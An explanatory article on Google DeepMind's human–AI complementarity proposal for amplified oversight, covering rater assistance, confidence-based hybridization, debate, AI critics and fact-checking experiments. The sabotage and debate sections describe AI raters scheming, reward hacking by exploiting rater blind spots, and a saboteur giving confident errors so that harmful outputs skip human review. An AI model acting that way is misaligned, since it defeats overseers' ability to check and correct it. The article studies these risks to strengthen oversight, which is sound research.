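# Human–AI complementarity as a goal for amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

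## What did the December 2024 post propose?

In December 2024, four safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed human–AI complementarity as a goal for checking AI systems' work. Complementarity means that people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. A doctor and a diagnostic program achieve it if together they misdiagnose fewer patients than either would alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, the researchers reasoned that people and AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses, so a combination should be able to judge AI outputs better than either can alone (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Ten months later, a research paper with the same title reported the experiments behind the argument (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

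### What ratings are for

A rater is a person or AI system that judges an AI output. The rater may label the output, for example as accurate or inaccurate, or choose the better of two answers.

During training, ratings determine which behaviour a model learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers use those comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) matches the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the original model directly on the comparisons. In the July 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) named both as the typical approaches and pointed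 out that both assume people can, more or less, tell good behaviour from bad. If raters tend to prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, the reward model will score the false answer higher and training will produce more answers like it.

Companies also use ratings to evaluate models and to monitor them in use. For evaluation, raters score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and for monitoring, they look for errors or harmful behavior. Mistakes in these ratings don't change the model, but they mislead the company about what the model does.

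A person can judge a two-line answer about a capital city at a glance, but judging a page of medical advice or a long computer program takes time and specialist knowledge. Small error rates also add up. In the fact-checking task that Jain and colleagues set, a sentence counts as accurate only if every factual claim in it is accurate. A rater who judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get every claim right in about 90% of two-claim sentences and 36% of twenty-claim pages. Extra time stops helping once the model knows the subject better than the rater does. Bridgers's talk included a picture of two lines crossing at the point where people can no longer adequately supervise what the model generates.

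### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. Bridgers still used the older name, "scalable oversight", in her talk, but the December post put "amplified" first and gave the older name in brackets. The newer name fits the definition more closely. If a company had an AI system do all its rating, it could check almost any number of outputs, which would scale its oversight without improving anyone's ability to supervise.

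For this field the post proposed a result to aim for. If A stands for accuracy, complementarity requires

A(people with AI) > max(A(people alone), A(AI alone)).

Many helpful tools meet only the weaker condition that people do better with the tool than without it. An assistant that raises raters' scores from 60% to 80% meets this condition, but it does not achieve complementarity if the AI alone scores 85%. Researchers also cannot establish complementarity from a single decision. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that they can compute the measure only afterwards, against the right answers. In rating experiments, these reference answers are called golden labels.

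The condition can be met even when the person is less accurate than the AI, as long as the person correctly rates some of the outputs the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI rates 90 of 100 outputs correctly and a person rates 80 correctly. If the person is right about six of the AI's ten errors, a supervisor who always knew whom to believe would get 96 right. If the person is wrong about all ten, the supervisor would get 90 right, the same as the AI alone.

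### One sentence, two methods

The post named two ways to achieve human–AI complementarity. In rater assistance, an AI helps a human rater before the rater decides. Hybridization combines separate human and AI judgments, usually by choosing whose judgment to use for each item.

Jain and colleagues show a sample report from their AI fact-checker on a sentence describing strawberries as a good source of vitamin C. A rater without help would search the web, read a few pages and mark the sentence accurate or inaccurate.

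With rater assistance, the AI searches for the evidence. It splits the sentence into two claims: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily intake. It runs one search on strawberries and another on the daily requirement, picks out quotations and writes a short argument. Adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 g of strawberries supply 58.8 mg, so both claims hold. In its report, the AI rates the sentence "accurate" with 95% confidence. The human rater then reads the report, or the parts the designers choose to show, and makes the decision.

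Which parts of the AI's output a rater sees matters even in a case this mild. One of the quotations, from an article on antioxidants in berries, gives the usual vitamin C content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The AI's argument about daily intake uses the 58.8 mg figure and omits that range. At the bottom of the range, 100 g would cover an eighth of an adult's daily need. The verdict may well still be right, but a rater who sees only "accurate, 95%" and not the quotations won't know there is a lower range to consider.

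Under hybridization, the human rates the sentence without seeing the AI's report, the AI rates it too, and a rule picks one of the two ratings. Jain and colleagues based the rule on confidence, a score for how likely a rater's answer is to be right. They used the AI's rating if its confidence was above a cutoff, and the human's rating otherwise. The strawberry sentence, at 95%, would keep the AI's rating, and in practice nobody would need to pay a person to look at it. At 55%, the human's rating would probably have been used. Such a rule needs good calibration, meaning that confidence matches actual accuracy. If an AI reports 95% confidence but is wrong a third of the time, the rule will use its rating for many sentences that a person should have rated.

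If the person and the AI both rate a sentence wrongly, choosing between their ratings cannot correct the error. Assistance sometimes can, because a person who reads the AI's evidence may reach a conclusion that neither would have reached alone. But assistance can also lead a person to abandon a correct answer, which separate ratings avoid. Designers can combine the two methods by sending people only the sentences on which the AI has low confidence and helping them rate those. King's College London, announcing a later talk by Bridgers and Jain, noted that researchers had previously studied the two approaches in isolation. Combining them changes what kind of help is useful, because people then see the sentences on which the AI is most likely to be wrong.

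### A problem about people as well as machines

Making either method work requires finding out which skills people and AI systems each have, when to believe each of them, and how AI can improve a person's reasoning without doing it for them. The post assigns these questions to human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computer systems), cognitive science, psychology, philosophy and education. Machine learning can produce a more accurate and better calibrated AI rater, but it offers much less guidance on how people respond to a report that opens with a confident verdict.

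Raters can over-rely on the AI, following it when it is wrong and so doing worse than without its help, or under-rely on it, failing to use its help when it is right. Bridgers warned in her talk that a good average can hide both. In an invented example, an assistant is right about 80 of 100 sentences. Without it, raters get 60 of those 80 right and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 72. With it, they get 72 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, for a total of 80, which is what the AI would score alone. Their accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but they do worse than before on the sentences the assistant got wrong and still miss eight that it got right.

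Jain and colleagues write that researchers working on amplified oversight had until then looked mainly for machine-learning solutions and had not considered hybridization. The idea was already familiar in active learning, a branch of machine learning about choosing which data to label, where a common strategy is to send people the items on which the model is least confident. The post brought such methods to the supervision of AI systems, along with research on how people respond to machine advice.

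### How human–AI teams usually do

That research gives little reason to expect complementarity by default. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, a difference in standard deviations) but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Malone said in an MIT Sloan article that many people would have expected combinations to do quite a bit better.

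These are averages over very different results, and they do not give the share of teams that fell short. Two features of the experiments account for part of the spread:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
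| People better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One group of researchers ran the same experimental design on several tasks, and two of their results show the last contrast. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when to trust it.

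These results raise doubts about the post's proposal. Labelling an output accurate or inaccurate is a choice among fixed options, and amplified oversight is meant for a time when AI is more capable than its human overseers, so the work falls into the unfavourable row on both counts. Two of the usual remedies also look weak, because neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the experiments.

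The evidence is much more relevant to rater assistance than to hybridization, however. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 had an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to show whether dividing the task helps. Vaccaro and colleagues think the losses arise when people decide whom to trust, and a confidence rule takes that decision away from the rater. The experiments are also older than the AI raters now in use, and a result about crowdworkers and image classifiers from 2021 may not apply to them.

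### From a talk to a conference paper

The proposal grew out of the work of Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team. An earlier version of the post, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, credited six people equally: Vladimir Mikulik, Sophie Bridgers, Tian Huey Teh, Rishub Jain, Rory Greig and Lili Janzer. Bridgers came from cognitive science, where she had studied how people learn to exploit loopholes, such as when a child clears the floor by piling every toy on the bed. She worked in the laboratory's AGI safety and alignment team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe this team as the laboratory's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

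Bridgers had already presented much of the idea in her July 2024 talk. The team was looking for cases where human raters and AI together rate better than either does alone. It had chosen fact-checking as its test case because the task matters for safety, is already hard for people, and has right answers that are less open to dispute than judgments of preference or quality. The raters were weaker fact-checkers than the AI assistant, which was weaker than human experts, and the team wanted to see whether raters with the assistant could reach the experts' level. Bridgers had no results to share yet. In the talk, "hybridizing" meant switching between forms of assistance according to the model's confidence. In the post five months later, it meant combining human and AI ratings, and hybridization was as much a part of the plan as rater assistance.

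The post went up on 24 December 2024, with Rohin Shah as its fourth author after Bridgers, Jain and Greig. The six team members published the paper on 30 October 2025. They reported that hybridization did better at fact-checking than either people or AI alone, and that some forms of assistance helped while others led to over-reliance. The paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) in Montréal in June 2026.

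By then Jain had left Google DeepMind. Some of the team had found the gain over AI alone discouragingly small, but Jain thought the work had barely begun. That August, Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) reported on Sampura Research, the nonprofit he had co-founded to continue the work.

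## Why not rely on AI raters or on debate?

Jain and colleagues give three reasons not to replace all human raters with AI, even though AI would be faster and, on some tasks, more accurate. People may keep abilities that AI lacks, they are the source of information about human values, and AI raters might sabotage the rating. They add that even if AI took over the routine rating, people would still have to train and check the AI raters and, in Constitutional AI, where a model judges outputs against written rules, write those rules.

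### Abilities that AI raters lack

Current AI is what the paper calls "jagged". A system can beat people across a whole field and still fail on particular problems that people get right. If its confidence drops on those problems, a confidence rule can send them to people, and the team found such a group of sentences in its fact-checking experiments. But the rule doesn't catch confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI judges that decide when confident and escalate when unsure, reports confident errors, some on pairs of answers designed to mislead by their style. It concludes that these errors are a reason not to make any automated judge the sole arbiter of consequential decisions.

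Jain and colleagues also suggest that a mixed team might be harder to fool. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including outputs that exploit a rater's blind spot (reward hacking). If a person and an AI each independently missed 10% of bad outputs, requiring both to approve every output would let only 1% of the bad ones through. Confidence-based hybridization doesn't offer this protection, because it uses only one rater's judgment for each output. If the AI rater is confidently wrong about an output, no person reviews it, and a model in training could learn to produce more like it.

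### Who knows what people value?

The argument from values drew the sharpest response on the Alignment Forum. The exchange began with the claim that human values define a "slice" of data on which people are by definition more accurate than AI.

In the comments on the post by Bridgers and colleagues, a commenter whom Bridgers addresses as Charlie disagreed. Charlie wrote that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answer when asked about it indirectly, so their responses need interpretation before anyone can act on them. Charlie also wrote that AI will eventually be able to predict how people behave in new situations, so no plan should depend on AI being ignorant of people.

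Bridgers, replying for the authors, dropped the word "accuracy". People who are hurried or badly informed can misreport their own values. But a value is a human value only if people hold it, so people remain the source of information about it, however hard that information is to get. Charlie accepted this much. As an example of a better way to get this information, Bridgers described people writing a constitution for an AI. Carefully chosen participants would deliberate over a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into draft rules and show how those rules apply in different scenarios. The participants would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier.

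Charlie thought that making people more accurate would fail as a main strategy. People's conclusions shift with what they happen to have read and how someone frames the question, and snap judgments may be a part of being human that is worth keeping. Charlie thought an AI should instead learn an idea of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a capable AI could predict its verdict. If the prediction is right, the committee doesn't need to meet, and nobody gets the chance to manipulate its members.

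Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was right. Checking it takes some human input. If the check went well, people could give less input afterwards, but they would still need to give some because values change and systems drift. An AI that predicted human values perfectly might still deceive people about what it was doing, or behave differently once in use.

Charlie's argument shows that people can be the source of values without rating every output. A hundred real committee meetings might be enough to test a predictor that is then used in place of a million meetings. Bridgers's answer shows that people still have to hold those hundred meetings, and that knowing what people want is different from doing it. Together, the two arguments leave people a secure role as auditors, which is much less than a permanent place in the rating process. Neither side explains how to test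 predictions about proposals too complicated for the real committee to judge well.

The argument from values is also hard to reconcile with the definition of complementarity. If considered human endorsement is the golden label, people judging under ideal conditions score 100% by definition, and no human–AI team can beat them. On questions of value, complementarity makes sense only as a comparison between ordinary raters' judgments, made with limited time and knowledge, and the verdict people would reach after careful thought.

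### Sabotage

An AI rater capable enough to replace people may also be able to rate dishonestly. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, which found that leading models can scheme by pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. People can sabotage ratings too, as Jain and colleagues admit, but institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against bad actors.

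High average accuracy does not resolve this worry. A rater that is right 99% of the time is still dangerous if it chooses its errors to let harmful outputs through. It would presumably also give those ratings with high confidence, so a rule that sends people only low-confidence ratings would keep them from seeing the outputs they most need to check. The sabotage argument therefore supports human checks on a random sample of high-confidence ratings, which would also catch some unintentional errors. It gives much less support to showing people only the ratings the AI is unsure about.

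### Can people stay good at oversight?

All of this assumes that people are still able to judge. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI weakens this ability, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare failures that matter most. People who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, approve one request after another and stop reading closely. Over time they also lose the skill to do the task themselves.

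Training could make this worse. If developers count approvals as success, and tired overseers approve any plan that is fluent and easy to skim, the next model will produce more plans like these and its overseers will check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it. Their evidence for the loss of skill includes research on automation, programmers' accounts of reviewing code they no longer understand, and early brain recordings from people writing essays with AI. Much of this evidence concerns people using AI for their own work, so it may not apply to paid raters judging one sentence at a time. The raters in the DeepMind team's experiments got better with practice, but only over a few rounds of a single task, which is little evidence of how years of assisted rating would affect them.

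Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They partly accept that better tools would help, but note that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader. Their remedies include planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, having people regularly do the task without AI, and making them record their own view before they see the AI's. Hybridization already does the last of these when raters work without assistance, but it also takes away the easy cases, so raters lose some of the routine practice that maintains their skill.

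### How debate is supposed to work

Debate keeps a human judge but changes the judge's task. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the less capable judge picks the winner, which earns the reward in training. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and Jain and colleagues thank Irving for research leadership on the Rater Assist team. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the inventors expected honest argument to be the best strategy if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

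A conclusion might rest on two claims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level would have more than a million claims, too many for anyone to check. But if the conclusion is false and the steps between levels are sound, at least one of the two claims directly beneath it must be false. The honest debater names that claim, then a false claim beneath it, and after 20 steps the judge has a single small claim to check. The dishonest debater has to be ready to defend every path through the claims, though the judge follows only one.

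DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, gives the formal version. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, time that grows manageably with the size of the problem) can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than what such a judge could decide alone.

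The honest debater has to know which claim is false, though. In an "obfuscated argument", the dishonest debater builds a chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither side can locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a newer form of debate intended to avoid this problem.

Using a critic is simpler. One AI lists the faults in an output, and a person decides which of them are real. No opponent challenges the critic, so the person has to catch any faults it invents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two other methods, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, as ways to split a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise and put back together. Iterated amplification builds a training signal for hard problems by combining answers to easier subquestions. In recursive reward modelling, developers use human feedback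 to train AI helpers on simpler problems, then use the helpers on harder ones. Both methods depend on finding a good way to divide the problem. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) later tested decomposition in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

### What the debate experiments found

Most of the early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Two studies in 2022 did this with human debaters and found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy.

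Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and gave them hard questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and incurred a small penalty for continuing. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debate and 74% with human consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the two methods came out about equal, partly because GPT-4 was less convincing than humans when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant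 did so, compared with 60% for a human one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions from the same collection but stronger AI debaters, and this time AI debate clearly helped. For each argument, the debating model wrote 16 versions and another model picked the most persuasive.

| Study and judges | Who argued | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
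|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate.

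Hiding a story from the judge is an unusual handicap, however. People supervising a very capable AI may have all the information and still not follow the reasoning. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges of varying strength on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate outperformed consultancy on all of them. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate usually produced better answers than the judge gave alone, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate mostly lost its advantage over asking the judge directly. GPT-3.5 judged better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and both the weakest judge and the one as strong as the debaters did worse.

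Kenton and colleagues also let the arguing model choose its own side, which is closer to real use. Judges were as easily convinced by a lone consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right answer. When an opponent was present, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones.

Jain and colleagues sum up this research by writing that debate helps only when there is "knowledge asymmetry", meaning that the debaters know something the judge doesn't. The studies they cite for this can't establish that debate helps only in that case. Michael and colleagues never tried debate without a hidden text, and the two 2022 studies found no significant benefit even with one. Kenton and colleagues' results come much closer to supporting the claim, but GPT-3.5's gain is an exception. Jain and colleagues word the claim better in their appendix, where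 they write that the judge receives "little benefit" without the asymmetry.

Newer work weakens the claim further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports the benefit stated in its title, in a setup where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. It also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

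*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges with prior beliefs, which Michael and colleagues had avoided by using fiction. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61% (p = .028), while results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to decline. Human accuracy was compared only with people's beliefs before the debate, so the result doesn't show that debate is better than other ways of informing them. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that rise, from 50.56% to 58.43%, has a p-value of 1.0, so it isn't evidence of an effect. Still, the contrast between human and AI judges is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use weak models as stand-ins for people.

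### What critics add

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and ranked critiques of that code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on the rankings. In tests, experienced programmers reviewed code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

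Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT beat individual people but could not help human–AI teams exceed its own performance. That is true of how thoroughly reviewers covered the serious bugs, where teams did better than people alone but no better than CriticGPT alone. Teams also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, however. CriticGPT can be set to list more problems, real and false, or fewer of both, and McAleese and colleagues found that teams achieved a better combination of real and false reports than CriticGPT did at any setting they tried. If false alarms count as errors, this is a case of complementarity. Jain and colleagues cite the same trade-off elsewhere in the paper as an example of an AI weakness that a mixed team might cover.

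The critic also helped choose which answers people reviewed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless and asked people to review those where it flagged a problem. In 24% of cases, reviewers agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. When second raters looked at "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

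### A standard that debate could meet

Debate and critique are ways to help a judge, and complementarity is a standard for whether they help enough. Few debate studies have tested whether judges with this help beat the AI answering directly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) notes that earlier experiments generally compared debate with consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues say is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, which falls short of complementarity because GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% on comparable questions when it could read the story.

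Hybridization involves choosing which outputs people should judge, a choice that debate leaves open. For example, an AI might rate 900 of 1,000 outputs correctly, while people aided by debate would rate 850 correctly. Having people rate all of them would lower accuracy. But people could still help if 60 of the AI's 100 errors fall among the 200 outputs on which it is least confident, and people aided by debate rate 160 of those 200 correctly. Having people rate only those 200 leaves 40 human errors and 40 AI errors, so 920 outputs are rated correctly.

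Four months after the post, DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Rohin Shah as first author, said the laboratory would still focus its amplified oversight work "most heavily on debate", because researchers could study the theory before superhuman AI existed and language models now made experiments possible. A short subsection covered rater assistance and hybridization, and warned that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI. The paper nonetheless expressed optimism that any well-designed assistance should let a human–AI team outperform both its members. That is hard to take for granted, because such teams have a poor average record.

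It also called for work on amplified oversight to emphasise complementarity, and proposed debates about factual accuracy judged by human experts. The Rater Assist team's version of debate, which used crowdworkers and a single round of argument, did not make the crowdworkers more accurate.

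## Did people and AI together check facts better than either alone?

People and AI together checked facts slightly better than either did alone. Jain and colleagues tested 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Their AI fact-checker rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of people working without help was correct for 80.6%. Using people's ratings for the sentences where the AI was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When those people also had help from the AI, accuracy reached 91.3%, though practice may explain much of that last gain.

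### The sentences and the raters

The sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Jain and colleagues removed personal information and split the answers into sentences. Raters judged one sentence at a time because golden labels were more trustworthy for single sentences than for whole answers. In the paper's sample item, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini attributes the color to phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater judges the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which has the golden label "accurate".

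Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the golden label. Jain and colleagues dropped a sentence if any of the three thought it contained nothing to check. They reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate. But the main results depend on differences of one or two percentage points, so even a few dozen wrong labels could affect them.

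The raters were crowdworkers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Jain and colleagues selected them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After a short tutorial and a quiz, the raters spent the rest of an hour-long session searching the web and rating sentences. They could rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or choose "can't confidently assess". For scoring, "unsupported" and "disputed" counted as inaccurate, and "can't confidently assess" counted as a wrong answer.

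### How the fact-checker gets its confidence score

Jain and colleagues built the fact-checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by skilled raters. Newer models have long since surpassed Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Google Cloud, it was released in May 2024 and its last version was retired on 24 September 2025, five weeks before the paper came out.

The fact-checker takes every sentence through the same five steps as the one about strawberries. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, argues about each claim and rates the whole sentence. It looks for contradictions as well as support, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence to judge every claim. A separate program rejects any report that contains a quotation missing from the search results or an argument that cites no evidence.

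The fact-checker repeats this process 50 times for each sentence. On average, about 33 of the 50 reports pass the format check. The most common verdict among them becomes the AI's rating, and the share of valid reports with that verdict becomes the confidence score. If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 valid reports, confidence is 20/33, or 0.61. If it is "accurate" in 30, confidence is 0.91. The score can't fall below 0.5, because in practice the AI used only two verdicts.

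This score measures how consistent the AI is, so a mistake it makes in all 50 reports would get a confidence of 1. On these sentences, though, consistency was a fairly good guide to accuracy. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave of experiments, people rated all 1,918 sentences without help, with about five ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority rating for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues also give 84.7% for the same majority vote, without explaining the difference. Both majority-vote figures are below the AI's 87.7%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result for hybridization, which depends only on how people did on the sentences sent to them.

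The rule sent people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. There were 280 of these, or 14.6% of the set. On them the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain over the whole set is therefore

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

which takes the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. That is about 30 more sentences right, and about 13% fewer errors. The improvement over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = .012).

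Collecting the human ratings also took a lot of time. Five ratings for each of 280 sentences come to roughly 1,500 ratings. Raters in a later wave completed 13 an hour. At that pace, the work would take about 115 hours, or nearly four hours for each extra sentence rated correctly.

Better raters could have raised overall accuracy further, but only to about 93.5%, even if they had rated all 280 of their sentences perfectly. The AI made about 236 errors in all, and about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences that no person checked under this rule. Correcting those errors would take a better AI, or a way to find the sentences on which it is confident but wrong.

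Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they report the result, which they name as a key limitation. A cutoff chosen this way tends to perform better on those sentences than it would on new ones. This probably inflates the 1.6-point gain a little, but it is unlikely to have created the gain, since a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Xu and colleagues later avoided the problem by setting their cutoffs on a separate 40% of their items.

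### Which parts of the AI's report help?

The next question was whether the AI could help people check the 280 sentences it was least sure about. The AI was less accurate on these sentences than people working alone, which was a reason to doubt that it could help. But a report with the wrong verdict can still contain a useful quotation, and a reader may notice a flaw in its reasoning.

Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments side by side, each with different participants. One group worked without help. The other nine saw some version of the AI's report, with a warning that it could mislead them:

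- One group saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the "evidence", meaning the quotations that the AI had picked out.
- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- One saw a debate, with a report arguing for each side.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual ratings, without majority voting, on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
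|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row. For raters without help, Jain and colleagues give 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another. Their statistical tests use the lower figure, which also fits their separate results for right and wrong verdicts. If the higher figure were correct, the gain from evidence would be four points instead of six.

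Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters much more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. Bridgers had warned that a good average could hide this pattern. The AI was right about roughly 169 of the 280 sentences. Raters gained the equivalent of 25 correct answers on those but lost 18 on the other 111, a net gain of only seven. They still relied too much on the AI when they were also shown its confidence score, even though the score was low on every one of these sentences.

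Raters who saw only the evidence gained fewer correct answers where the AI was right, but lost none where it was wrong. They still under-relied on the AI, misjudging about a fifth of the sentences it had got right, compared with 14% for raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts.

Part of the reason may be that the evidence can be sound even when the verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. If the AI quoted a sound source but drew the wrong conclusion from it, people who saw only the quotation did not see the mistake. The researchers point out that judging each part of the report separately would measure over-reliance better.

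#### How firm are these differences?

Evidence was the only form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly above the level without help (p = .023). But this was one of nine comparisons with the group without help, and Jain and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would occur about one time in five. The result for evidence doesn't meet the Bonferroni threshold of about .0056, which is the usual .05 divided by the number of tests.

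Showing evidence also did not clearly beat most of the other forms of help. Its lead was significant over debate and over showing the verdict with a confidence score, but not over the other six. The experiment better supports a warning about persuasive reports than the claim that evidence helps. When the AI was wrong, showing its reasoning and verdict together did harm, with or without the confidence score, and both results (p < .001) would survive the correction.

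Earlier work supports the claim about evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some participants saw Wikipedia passages, and others saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. Overall accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, against 59% with neither, and both gains were significant after a Bonferroni correction. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation got only 35% right, compared with 54% for those who read the passages and 49% for those with no help.

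Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an explanation. When people saw both, their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong was 43%, still below the 54% with passages alone.

A newer experiment found less harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could click to open two evidence documents. They accepted wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation and 39.5% of the time with one that justified the verdict, but the difference was not significant. Nearly everyone opened some of the evidence, and participants said they used it more than any other information.

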